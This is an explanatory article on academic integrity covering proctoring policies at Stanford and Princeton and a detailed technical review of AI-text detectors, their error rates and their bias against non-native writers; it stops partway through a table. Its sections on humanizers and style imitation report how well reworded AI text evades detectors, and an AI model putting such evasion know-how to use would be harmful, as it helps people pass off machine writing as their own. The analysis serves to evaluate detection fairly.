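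Poehlmann went on to co-chair the Academic Integrity Working Group, which Stanford formed in 2024 to study academic dishonesty and run a multi-year trial of proctoring. Instructors who took part told the group that proctoring helped them assess what students had learned, made the standards clearer and reduced students' frustration. One participating student called it "more of a fair level playing field", according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026).

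That account does not include a rate of cheating, with or without proctors. The group could have tested whether proctoring reduced cheating by assigning some sections of a course to proctored exams and others to unproctored ones, then comparing anonymous admissions or suspiciously similar answers. The favorable reactions do show that participants found supervision tolerable, which matters because Stanford students had earlier largely opposed it. They feared a more hostile campus and thought unconscious bias might lead proctors to watch Black and brown students more closely. The published feedback does not address the fear of bias.

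Older survey evidence can't replace such a comparison. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Honor System* (1979) cites a national study from the early 1960s that found twice as much cheating in closely proctored exams as in lightly supervised ones. Instructors who expected cheating probably supervised more closely, since proctors can hardly have caused the extra cheating.

Stanford's Faculty Senate voted unanimously on April 23, 2026 to allow proctoring of in-person exams, after both student legislatures had approved it. Proctoring has been permitted since September 1 but is not required, according to Stanford Student Affairs' guidance for instructors, *Updates to Stanford’s Policy on Proctoring* (2026). A bylaw recommends that departments treat all sections of a course alike. Poehlmann said the group did not want to mandate proctoring because courses and assessments vary so much. Princeton, by contrast,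 requires staff to supervise every in-class exam.

News coverage of the first proctored term has not yet included results. The discussion of discipline at Stanford's October senate meeting was about penalties. Schmidt (2026), in *Faculty Senate reviews AI disciplinary policy*, reports that students who lose credit for a class because of a violation can retake it for full credit, and that their transcript then shows no sign of the violation. The interim head of the disciplinary office warned that AI violations would continue if the university implied they were no "big deal". Gupta (2026), in *A midterm through two lenses*, gives a teaching assistant's light-hearted account of supervising physics exams. It describes writing down names and making sure nobody kept a calculator, and mentions no cheating.

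The Princeton Honor Committee's latest five-year statistics show a rise in AI-related cases, according to The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026). The statistics came out in late September, only weeks into the first term with proctors, so they cover the period before proctoring.

### Silence before ChatGPT

Peer reporting was failing long before AI. In 1978 two members of a Princeton committee surveyed 529 students, and 18%, or about 95, said they had witnessed a violation of the code. Yet the Honor Committee was hearing only 5 to 10 cases a year from the whole university. Of the students surveyed, 44% said they would not turn in a violator they did not know, and 65% would not turn in a friend.

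Cheating was common before chatbots. In The Daily Princetonian's survey of the Class of 2022, who graduated months before ChatGPT's release, 36% said they had broken the Honor Code, a higher share than in the classes of 2025 and 2026. The pandemic may explain part of this, as the newspaper reported that Honor Code cases tripled during it compared with a typical year. Stanford's rise from 136 to 393 violations happened over the same period. Middlebury College's economics department had already decided to proctor its exams in 2014.

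AI has added to the problem since then, though the number of proven cases is small. Cipriano (2025), in *What's Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?*, reports that Princeton's Honor Committee found seven students responsible for using unauthorized material in exams between 2015 and 2020, and 14 between 2020 and 2025. Unauthorized material includes AI as well as older aids such as notes.

The larger change is in what students want. In the 1977 poll, 93% of Princeton undergraduates preferred the honor system to having professors proctor exams, and 5% favored supervision. Students were already unwilling to report one another, but 57% said cheating was "pretty rare". Once many students suspected their classmates of using AI on their phones, unsupervised exams began to look unfair to those who followed the rules. Conrad similarly thought ChatGPT had helped the Stanford pilot win approval in student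 government by making existing problems clearer.

### Take-home writing

Both new rules apply only to in-person exams, so a student who has a chatbot write an essay at home is as likely to be caught as before. The Princeton committee that handles such cases recorded 42 academic infractions in 2023-24, only 10 of which involved illicit use of AI on take-home work. In the 2025 senior survey, 25% of arts students and 37% of engineering students said they had used a language model on an assignment when it was not allowed.

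The following year those shares rose to 27% and 46%, although only 24.8% of the whole class said they had cheated in violation of the Honor Code. So at least some seniors used AI where an instructor had banned it and did not consider this cheating. Proctors cannot correct that misunderstanding, and classmates may well share it, in which case they would have little reason to report anyone.

Instructors are also reluctant to report students. Professors told Cipriano that evidence of AI use is hard to find and that accusations carry high stakes. Daniel Notterman, a molecular biologist, said he wanted to be able to believe students who told him they had not used AI, but he replaced his take-home midterm with an exam written by hand in class. Michael Brinley, a historian, dropped essays from his Soviet history course in favor of quizzes, an oral midterm and an in-person final.

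Stanford instructors have made similar changes. Kathryn Stoner, a political scientist, replaced a take-home midterm with an exam proctored by online software because she was worried about AI. One student had technical trouble and had to write the essay exam by hand. Courses that still assign writing need other rules. Weiner (2026) reports in *COLLEGE and PWR implement new policies* that Stanford's first-year liberal education program and its writing program adopted AI policies that October.

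Supervised exams can test much of what an essay tests, but they cannot replace work that takes weeks of reading and revision. David Bell, a Princeton historian, stopped assigning a take-home midterm paper because of cheating but kept the final research paper, which he considers too important to drop. He hopes students will write it themselves and says he will keep preaching against AI.

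## How AI-text detectors work and how often they are wrong

Proctors and classmates cannot watch a student write an essay at home, so institutions that want to check such work without relying on the writer often turn to a detector. The best detectors are now very accurate on text that is entirely human or entirely AI-written, but much less reliable on very short texts and on text that a person drafted and a model then edited. These differences have to do with how detectors score text, which they do in several ways.

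### Perplexity

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one, usually a likely one. A detector can run the same calculation on a finished text to find the probability of each token the writer used.

Perplexity measures how surprising those tokens are on average. For a text of L tokens, where p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

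log perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) ÷ L

Take the sentence "Honesty is the best policy", with invented but plausible probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Token | Honesty | is | the | best | policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| −log probability | 6.91 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The bottom row adds up to 8.79, and dividing by 5 gives a log perplexity of 1.76. The perplexity is e^1.76, or about 5.8, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about six equally likely tokens. If the writer ends the sentence with "gamble" instead, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 23. The simplest kind of detector flags any text whose perplexity is below a threshold, because models tend to produce predictable text.

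The original version of GPTZero, a commercial detector popular with teachers, combined perplexity with burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies across a text. But predictable text is not always AI-written. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that perplexity methods fail on human documents that were in a model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. Plain, conventional prose also has low perplexity, which is one reason people worry that detectors will wrongly flag non-native writers.

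Detectors that rely on perplexity can also miss AI text about an odd subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The text had higher perplexity than typical human writing, because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" are unlikely to appear together without the prompt, which the detector doesn't have. They call this the capybara problem.

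### Comparing probabilities without training

Hans and colleagues' detector, Binoculars, deals with the problem by asking how surprising the text is compared with what a language model would have written in the same place. It uses two closely related models. The first measures the perplexity of the text itself. The detector then takes the tokens that one model would have predicted at each point and measures how surprising the other finds them, a quantity called cross-perplexity. The score is a ratio:

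Binoculars score = log perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

Binoculars divides a passage's log perplexity by its log cross-perplexity. An odd subject raises both, so it has little effect on the score. The capybara passage had a log perplexity of 2.20 and a score of 0.73, so its log cross-perplexity was about 3.0. Its wording was unusually predictable for that subject. Binoculars flags any score below 0.901, so it flagged this passage correctly.

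Fast-DetectGPT compares a passage with alternatives to it. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), who built it, start from the idea that a model leans toward statistically likely words while a person chooses words for their meaning. The detector goes through the passage and, at each position, draws other tokens that a model might have put there, given the words before it. This yields 10,000 alternative versions by default. The detector works out the log probability of each version, then the average and the standard deviation across all of them:

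score = (log probability of the passage − average for the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation

Fast-DetectGPT scores a passage by how many standard deviations its log probability is above the average for alternative passages. If the passage has a log probability of −250 and the alternatives average −280 with a standard deviation of 10, the score is 3. Bao and colleagues found that machine-generated text typically scores around 3 and human text close to 0. An earlier detector, DetectGPT, had a second model rewrite the passage about a hundred times and scored each rewrite separately. Fast-DetectGPT runs about 340 times faster because it needs only one pass over the text.

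Neither method needs to be trained on AI writing, so both should in principle work on models their designers have never seen. In 2024 Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text while flagging only 0.01% of human text. It has more trouble with newer models. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested both detectors on peer reviews written by language models, with each threshold set so that the detector flagged no human reviews in a calibration set. Fast-DetectGPT caught every review that two older models had written from simple prompts, but only 72% of the reviews from a more varied group that included newer models. Binoculars' detection rate fell from 51% to 22%.

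### Trained classifiers

Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS used on its position papers, is a neural network trained on labeled examples of human and AI writing. Emi and Spero, who work for the company that sells it, began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common. For many of these, they had language models write a "mirror", a text of the same length on the same subject. For an essay, they might ask a model to suggest a title and then write an essay with that title. Without mirrors, the network could learn to tell the two groups apart by topic or length, which would be useless on student essays that all answer the same question.

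The detector's accuracy leveled off at about 40,000 training examples per type of writing, because most texts were too easy to classify for the network to learn more from them. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained detector over the whole pool of human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged as AI-written, a technique known as hard negative mining. They added up to 10,000 of these documents per type of writing to the training set, each with a new AI-written mirror, and trained the detector again. They repeated this procedure until the detector stopped improving.

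The company measured the effect on about 4 million human documents that it had kept out of training. The false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% overall, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. It also fell on student writing, from 0.75% to 0.04%, even though the company had too few student essays to mine them for the detector's mistakes. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but the method explains why trained detectors now make far fewer false accusations than the perplexity tools of 2023.

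A trained classifier can also pick up on features that nobody specified. Shan and colleagues found that "notably" appeared 27 times as often in model-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. Newer versions of Pangram draw on EditLens, a method that estimates how much a model has edited a text, and label text as human, AI or mixed. Current versions of GPTZero also use a trained classifier and have a mixed category.

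### Error rates on unedited text

The most detailed independent comparison of detectors is *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by the economists Jabarian and Imas. They collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020 from news articles, blog posts, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews, then had four language models each write 1,992 matching passages. They ran all the passages through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and RoBERTa, a free detector trained on the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

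Detectors use different scoring scales, so a score of 0.5 means something different for each. Jabarian and Imas therefore also set a cap on the false positive rate, adjusted each detector's threshold to meet it, and recorded how much AI text the detector then missed. The table gives percentages, with ranges across the four models that wrote the AI passages.

| Detector | Human text flagged, threshold 0.5 | AI text missed, threshold 0.5 | AI text missed, cap of 1% | AI text missed, cap of 0.5% |
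|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 1.3–2.7 | 0.05–0.3 | 0.1–0.35 |
| GPTZero | 0.7 | 0.3–2.9 | 0.2–2.9 | 100 |
| Originality.ai | 0.1 | 2.7–37.3 | 0.4–13.7 | 0.8–23.0 |
| RoBERTa | 95.0 | 0.5–1.8 | over 99 | over 99 |

Pangram missed less AI text under the false positive caps than at a threshold of 0.5 because it had flagged no human text at 0.5, which left room to lower the threshold. GPTZero missed 100% of AI text under the 0.5% cap because it scored 0.7% of the human passages as high as AI text, so any threshold strict enough to meet the cap flagged nothing at all. For a school that could accept seven false flags per thousand human texts, GPTZero would be nearly as good as Pangram. RoBERTa is useless for detecting text from current models.

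These results probably make the detectors look somewhat more accurate than they are. Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure errors. Their human texts came from public collections, and commercial detectors may have trained on some of them. The sample contains no student essays, and it is too small to confirm the lowest error rates. A detector that flags none of 1,992 human texts could still have a false positive rate as high as about 0.15%, or one text in 670.

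Larger samples support the low figure for Pangram. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022. It flagged two of them, which matches the company's claim of about one false positive in 10,000. They also tested a smaller model that the company has released publicly. They set its threshold to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of English web pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones from before 2022. The errors clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates caused many of them. An institution that sets its own threshold using published test data could underestimate its false positive rate by a similar margin.

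The best evidence on student writing comes from university applications. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports how GPTZero and Pangram classified essays submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors very rarely labeled these essays "AI". Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use raised Pangram's false positive rate sharply and GPTZero's only a little. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the analysis both counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower-confidence ones. Since each applicant submits several essays, the chance that at least one is falsely flagged is higher than the rate for a single essay.

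Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, ran a smaller test on detector versions from June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words each from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of them fiction. Epoch AI also had three leading models write 297 passages from prompts of a few words. Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two.

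Another comparison, *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), ranks seven detectors in a similar order at their default thresholds. Pangram scored 0.982, GPTZero 0.909 and Originality.ai 0.897. Originality.ai caught more AI text than some of its rivals but also flagged more human text, so a buyer who looks only at detection rates could choose the wrong product.

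Detectors that do well on test collections can do worse elsewhere. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts. But each detector missed about 30% of 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had identified as publishing AI-generated material, and the two disagreed about 19 of the articles. Nobody could confirm how each article was written, so some may have been human work and the true miss rate could be lower. Another possible explanation for the misses is that people who publish AI text for money revise it or use more elaborate prompts than researchers do.

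Detectors are weaker in languages other than English. In Visokay and colleagues' tests, Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI-written texts in those languages, Pangram's free model caught 36%, and Binoculars caught 15%.

### Short passages

A detector has less evidence when a text is short. Most scores that use token probabilities are averages over all the tokens, and an average over 20 tokens varies much more by chance than an average over 200. A threshold that works well for long texts will therefore wrongly classify some short human texts as AI-written.

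Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out how large this effect should be. Suppose a threshold gives the desired false positive rate on texts of n₀ tokens, and human text scores the same on average at every length. On texts of n tokens the rate becomes:

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 2.33 for a desired rate of 1%. If a text is a quarter of the intended length, the square root is ½ and the product is 1.16. A normally distributed score exceeds 1.16 about one time in eight, so a detector meant to flag 1% of human texts would flag about 12% of them at this length.

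They then tested this on real text from Wikipedia, news articles and product reviews. With a threshold set to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), Binoculars flagged 17% of 50-token human passages and 29% of 10-token ones. But a simpler detector that uses only log probability flagged just 1% of the 10-token human passages, because human text scores as more surprising when there is little context. It also caught only about 4% of AI text at that length, even after Janga and Zhan had reset the threshold.

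Resetting the threshold for each text length kept false positives at 5%, but short texts still contained too little information for reliable detection. Binoculars caught 11% of 10-token AI passages and 59% of 200-token ones. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector return no verdict when a text is too short for it to be useful.

They did not test commercial detectors, which are considerably more accurate on short text. Among passages of fewer than 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's false positive rate was at most 2.5%, on restaurant reviews, and GPTZero's was at most 3.3%. GPTZero missed up to 20% of the AI-written restaurant reviews of that length, and Pangram missed up to 7%. These figures are rough because they come from only a few dozen passages per model. *SnapJudge* (2026), which introduces a detector for mathematical writing, found that Pangram 4's performance also depends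 heavily on length. The new detector's performance depends less on length, and it still caught 88% of AI-written prose passages under 100 words.

Length is not much of a problem for the 1,200-word essay in the earlier example. It matters more for discussion posts, short exam answers and application questions limited to 50 or 100 words. It also matters when a detector divides a long document into short windows and judges each one separately.

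### Imitation of an author's style

Detectors most easily catch text written from plain prompts. Epoch AI also had the three models write 297 passages in the style of particular authors from its human collection. Pangram missed 10% of these, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The percentage missed varied greatly by genre, as this table shows.

| Genre | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
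| Fiction | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Blog posts | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Scientific writing | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Each cell covers 99 passages, so the smaller differences mean little, but all three detectors did worst on scientific writing. Scientists follow strict conventions, which may hide the patterns typical of a model's writing. This is a problem for scientific journals and conferences, because all their submissions are in that genre.

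Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss, since a model had written every word. If a "mixed" verdict counted as a detection, Pangram would have missed 6% of these texts and GPTZero 9%. An institution that investigates mixed verdicts would catch more AI-written texts, but the admissions essays suggest it would also question more of the honest writers.

### AI-edited text

To enforce a rule that allows AI for correcting language but not for drafting, a detector must distinguish between two kinds of text that both contain a model's wording. Published results on how well detectors do this look contradictory at first.

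Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half came from 2013–15, before language models could have written them, and the rest from 2023–25. They had a Gemini model edit each abstract and, separately, write a new one from the article. The table shows the percentage of abstracts that each detector flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

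| Version of the abstract | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 14.9 | 8.9 |
| Edited by the model | 64.4 | 37.6 | 80.1 | 48.5 |
| Newly written by the model | 97.4 | 84.3 | 97.3 | 85.1 |

The flags on recent original abstracts may be correct, since the researchers may have used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology abstracts but only 2% of those in chemistry. Abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, but theology's vocabulary cannot be enough by itself to trigger a flag, because neither detector flagged any theology abstracts from 2013–15.

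Karr and colleagues describe the edited abstracts as a stand-in for AI assistance that complies with the rules, and conclude that honest editing puts a writer at greater risk of sanctions than cheating with a humanizer. But the editing prompt told the model to rewrite the abstract so that it read better and more like a person's work, required it to change something, and did not limit it to grammar. A student who did this to an essay at Yeshiva University's UG 1 level, where AI may correct text but not rewrite it, would break the rule. The 38% to 80% flag rates therefore apply to rewritten text, which a teacher who bans rewriting would want flagged. Karr and colleagues acknowledge in their methods that they had not verified grammar-only editing.

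Saha and colleagues tried to limit a model to polishing 3,499 peer reviews that people had written by 2017. The model received only the review, with instructions to improve grammar, flow and clarity and to preserve the structure, meaning and technical content. They discarded any version more than a quarter longer than the original. On the harder part of their collection, which used newer models, Pangram labeled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero labeled 3.4%. In the same study, Pangram identified 98.3% of fully AI-written reviews and GPTZero identified 95.8%. Pangram flagged none of the untouched human reviews, and GPTZero flagged 1%.

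Much of the gap between 3% and 64% or more probably comes from what the model was asked to do. Part of it comes from the scoring, because Saha and colleagues counted only "AI" verdicts and treated "mixed" as acceptable. Pangram labeled about 22% of the polished reviews "mixed" and GPTZero about 86%. At a conference that bans all AI use, every polished review would be a violation, and Pangram would miss the 75% that it judged to be human.

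Saha and colleagues conclude that no conference can currently enforce a rule that permits AI only for polishing. They calculate that a 3% false positive rate across the more than 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025 would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. This assumes that every reviewer polished with AI. If a third did, there would be about 750, still far too many if each flag led directly to a penalty. The risk is smaller for grammar correction. In their tests, edits like those the writing assistant Grammarly suggests did not produce the notable false positive rates that translation and other polishing did.

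When the prompt included the paper under review, or did not tell the model to preserve the content, a model asked to polish a review sometimes added points that the reviewer had not made. Pangram labeled around 20% of these reviews "AI". A reviewer could therefore intend to follow the rule and still submit a review containing someone else's ideas, in which case the flag would be partly deserved. Reviews that a model had expanded from a person's main points received an "AI" label more than 90% of the time. For this reason, Saha and colleagues doubt Pangram's widely reported claim that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated.

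How often a detector flags AI-edited text can depend on how heavily the text was edited. In the *SnapJudge* tests, the free model released by Pangram's makers flagged 8% of texts after extremely minor polishing, 13% after minor polishing and 65% after major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT stayed between 1% and 2% at all three levels, so it would rarely flag a writer who used AI for editing, but it could not be used to enforce a ban on AI editing.

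The false positive rate also depends on what the tester counts as AI text. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) compares several definitions and finds that even Pangram has a high false positive rate under some of them. The paper recommends building and testing detectors for a specific use, such as one university's policy. Few institutions have the data to do this, since they would need essays whose writing history they know.

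NeurIPS rejected 178 position paper submissions, or 18.4%, for substantial AI use, mostly based on the share of each paper's windows that Pangram flagged. Most of the reviews Saha and colleagues collected are short enough to fit in one window, so their 3% error rate is roughly the rate for a single window. If errors in different windows were independent, a paper that was only polished with AI would almost never have half its windows flagged. But an author's habits run through the whole paper and could cause errors in many windows at once. Saha and colleagues have no evidence on whether this happens, and they warn against applying their rate to whole papers.

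### Humanized text

Humanizers are products that reword AI text to keep detectors from flagging it, and researchers disagree widely about how well detectors catch the reworded text. Three of the teams above ran AI text through a commercial humanizer. The table shows the percentage of the resulting texts that each detector missed.

| Test | Type of text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Reviews, news, blogs, novels, résumés | 0–5 | 26–77 |
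| Saha and colleagues | Peer reviews | 55 | 13 |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts | 97–99 | 96 |

The second and third teams even used the same company's product. Pangram's 55% miss rate on peer reviews would fall to 7% if "mixed" verdicts counted as detections. The remaining differences may come from the type of text, its length, and the versions of the humanizer and the detectors, which their makers update often. Karr and colleagues' figures also include the edited abstracts, many of which the detectors had missed to begin with. A claim that a detector is "robust to humanizers" therefore needs support from a recent test on the same kind of text.

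Using a humanizer can also backfire. GPTZero labeled 3% of Saha and colleagues' polished human reviews "AI", but 66% after they were humanized. A reviewer who had followed the rules and used a humanizer to avoid a false accusation would have made one far more likely. None of these studies established that the humanized text was still good, and Karr and colleagues did not check whether it kept its scientific meaning.

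### A theoretical limit and the reply to it

Detectors rely on statistical differences between AI and human text, so better models might eventually make detection impossible. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can perform when it judges the text alone, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023).

The limit concerns a measure called AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The limit depends on the total variation distance between human and AI text, or TV. To find it, take any set of possible texts and compare the probability that a human text falls in the set with the probability that an AI text does. TV is the largest difference that any set can produce. It is 0 if the two kinds of text have exactly the same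 distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The result is:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector with that score would rate a random AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a random human text about two times in three.

The texts a detector flags form a set, so the share of AI texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. AUROC is the average share of AI texts caught across all false positive rates from 0 to 1. The most a detector can catch at each rate is that rate plus TV, capped at 100%, and averaging this limit gives the formula for the highest possible AUROC.

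The limit doesn't specify how large TV is in practice, but measured results imply a minimum. Pangram's lowest AUROC in Jabarian and Imas's main tests was 0.9979, on restaurant reviews by Gemini. By the formula, an AUROC that high requires a TV of at least about 0.93. Text that models write from ordinary prompts is therefore still very different from human text in the same genre, even if readers don't notice the difference. Hans and colleagues similarly take the success of detectors as evidence that models imitate human writing imperfectly. TV is presumably lower for text in the style of a particular author, and lower still for a person's draft with a few corrections.

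Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that even a small difference between human and AI text becomes detectable with enough samples. If the best test flags 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. That test is right only 60% of the time on a single text, but the majority verdict on 101 independent texts from the same source is right about 98% of the time. The number of texts needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV roughly quadruples it.

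This reply helps a platform that wants to know whether an account posting thousands of product reviews is a bot. It helps an instructor less because, as Janga and Zhan point out, the result gives the number of whole texts needed, and a student hands in one essay. Their own formula has the same inverse-square form but applies to the tokens within a single text. They estimate that the simple log-probability detector would need about 1,100 tokens (about 800 words) to catch 80% of AI text with a 5% false positive rate. A longer essay therefore helps, although neighboring words depend on each other and so add less information than independent samples would. The calculation also assumes that the whole text has one source. If a student writes the first half of an essay and a chatbot the second, a longer essay gives the detector more human text as well as more AI text.

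## False positives for non-native English writers

Critics often object that detectors mistake the work of people who learned English as a second language for AI writing. Most of the evidence comes from one study of the detectors on sale in early 2023. Later tests suggest that the leading commercial detectors now rarely make this mistake on unedited text, but vendors ran many of those tests, and none establishes the error rate on text written today.

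### The 2023 study

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, March 2023) reports a test of seven detectors, including GPTZero and Originality.ai, on two sets of human-written essays. One set was 91 essays for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, all written by 2020 and posted on a Chinese educational forum, and the other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated (61.3% in the published version), compared with 5.2% of the eighth-grade essays. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

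Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, so a model can predict their next word more easily. They use fewer unexpected words like "gamble", which raised perplexity when it replaced "policy" in the earlier example.

The data fit this explanation. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. Among 1,574 papers accepted by ICLR 2023, whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release, abstracts by authors in countries where English is not the native language also had lower perplexity, even after the analysis controlled for review scores.

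The team then changed only the wording of the essays. They asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, and the average false positive rate fell from 61.2% to 11.8%. When they asked it to simplify the eighth-grade essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%.

The drop in flagged TOEFL essays is the more convincing of these results. ChatGPT had reworded those essays, so a detector that recognized AI wording should have flagged more of them, but these detectors flagged far fewer. ChatGPT had also reworded the eighth-grade essays, so some of the new flags there may have been correct. The detectors were also easy to mislead about AI-written text. They caught up to 100% of 31 college application essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13% after the model had revised them in "literary language".

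The study has two main weaknesses. First, its 91 essays came from one website and one kind of exam. Chance cannot explain a gap between 61% and 5%, but we can infer little from so narrow a sample about, for example, a Spanish-speaking doctoral student. Second, the comparison group is a poor match, because eighth-graders differ from TOEFL candidates in age, education and the task they were given. Candidates who have rehearsed stock phrases for an exam may write predictably for reasons that have little to do with being non-native speakers. Liang and colleagues called the work a pilot study and noted that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, by then an old model.

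*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a 2026 review in medical education, still reports a median false positive rate of 55.7% for non-native writers across six experiments, against 3.2% for native speakers. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation on a single submission. The later tests of GPTZero and Pangram found no gap close to that size.

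### The vendors' replies

Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, objected that the TOEFL essays were all shorter than 150 words and that its own detector does not score texts that short. It then tested up to 2,000 essays in each of four groups, split by whether the writer was a native English speaker and whether the essay had at least 300 words. For the longer essays, the difference in error rates between native and non-native writers was small and not statistically significant. For essays of 150 to 300 words, the difference was larger and the error rates were significantly above the company's 1% target.

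In Turnitin's own data, short texts by non-native writers did draw more false flags, which supports part of the original complaint. Turnitin had raised its minimum length from 150 to 300 words to reduce false positives, and this also excludes the texts where the gap was widest. A detector without such a minimum offers no similar protection when an instructor pastes in a 120-word discussion post.

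Other companies have since published results on the student essay collections that Turnitin used. The table shows the percentage of human-written texts that each detector flagged. Turnitin's figures are as reported in Emi (2025), *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?*

| Detector | Length of texts | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin (2023) | 300 words or more | 1.4 | 1.3 |
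| Pangram (2025) | 300 words or more | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| GPTZero (2026) | 300 words or more | 0 | 0 |

Emi, who works for Pangram, also reports a larger test with no minimum length. Pangram flagged eight of 25,021 texts by English learners (0.032%) and none of the 91 TOEFL essays. Emi describes this as not significantly higher than the company's general rate of 0.01%. But that rate would produce only two or three flags on average, and eight or more would occur by chance in only about one in 230 tests. Pangram therefore probably does flag learners' writing slightly more often than other text, by about two extra flags per 10,000 texts.

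GPTZero published the most recent figures in November 2026. Version 5.0 of its detector flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays, none of 914 essays by English learners in American schools, and none of 13,461 longer texts by non-native writers in five other collections. A detector that flags none of 914 texts could still have a false positive rate of about 0.3%, but for the 13,461 texts that upper limit is about 0.02%. GPTZero took the 914 essays from a part of a larger collection that it had kept out of training. If it trained on the rest, the test essays would have resembled its training data more than a new student's work would.

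Originality.ai defended its detector with weaker evidence. In *Are AI Checkers Biased Against Non-Native English Speakers?*, Gillham, the company's founder, criticizes the 2023 study's small sample and its comparison with eighth-graders, then reports that Originality.ai flagged 81 of 1,607 essays (5%) written for the IELTS, another English test. He concludes from this rate that the detector is not biased. But he tested no essays by native speakers, so his result cannot show whether they are flagged less often. A 5% false positive rate would also be a serious problem in a classroom, and Gillham says the product is not for academic use.

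All these companies chose their own tests, which used mostly school essays and language exercises. Turnitin said it could find no comparable public collection of full-length university papers by native and non-native writers. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reports that Turnitin also declined to let journalists test its detector.

Emi also describes a 2024 study by ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test. ETS researchers trained their own simple detectors, which used perplexity among other features, and found no bias across about 2,000 writing samples from non-native test-takers. This suggests that training on enough non-native writing can remove the bias. The study did not include commercial detectors, so it doesn't show that the bias has been removed from them.

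### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Comparisons between native and non-native writers involve different people, who often write about different things. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) avoided this in *Style as a Confound* by comparing documents with their edited versions. They obtained 135,389 documents that non-native speakers had sent to Wordvice, an English editing company, between 2018 and 2025, along with the versions that its native-speaking editors returned. About half were academic manuscripts and more than a third were admissions documents. The median length was 950 words.

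Wordvice's rules let editors use AI to catch mechanical errors but not to rewrite. In the median document, editors' deletions and additions came to 17.5% of the original's length. Park and colleagues ran 13 openly available detectors on the original and edited versions. To measure false positives, they used documents from 2018 to 2022, when AI use was negligible. The table shows the percentage that each of seven detectors flagged.

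| Detector | Method | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Average token probability | 99.8 | 99.9 |
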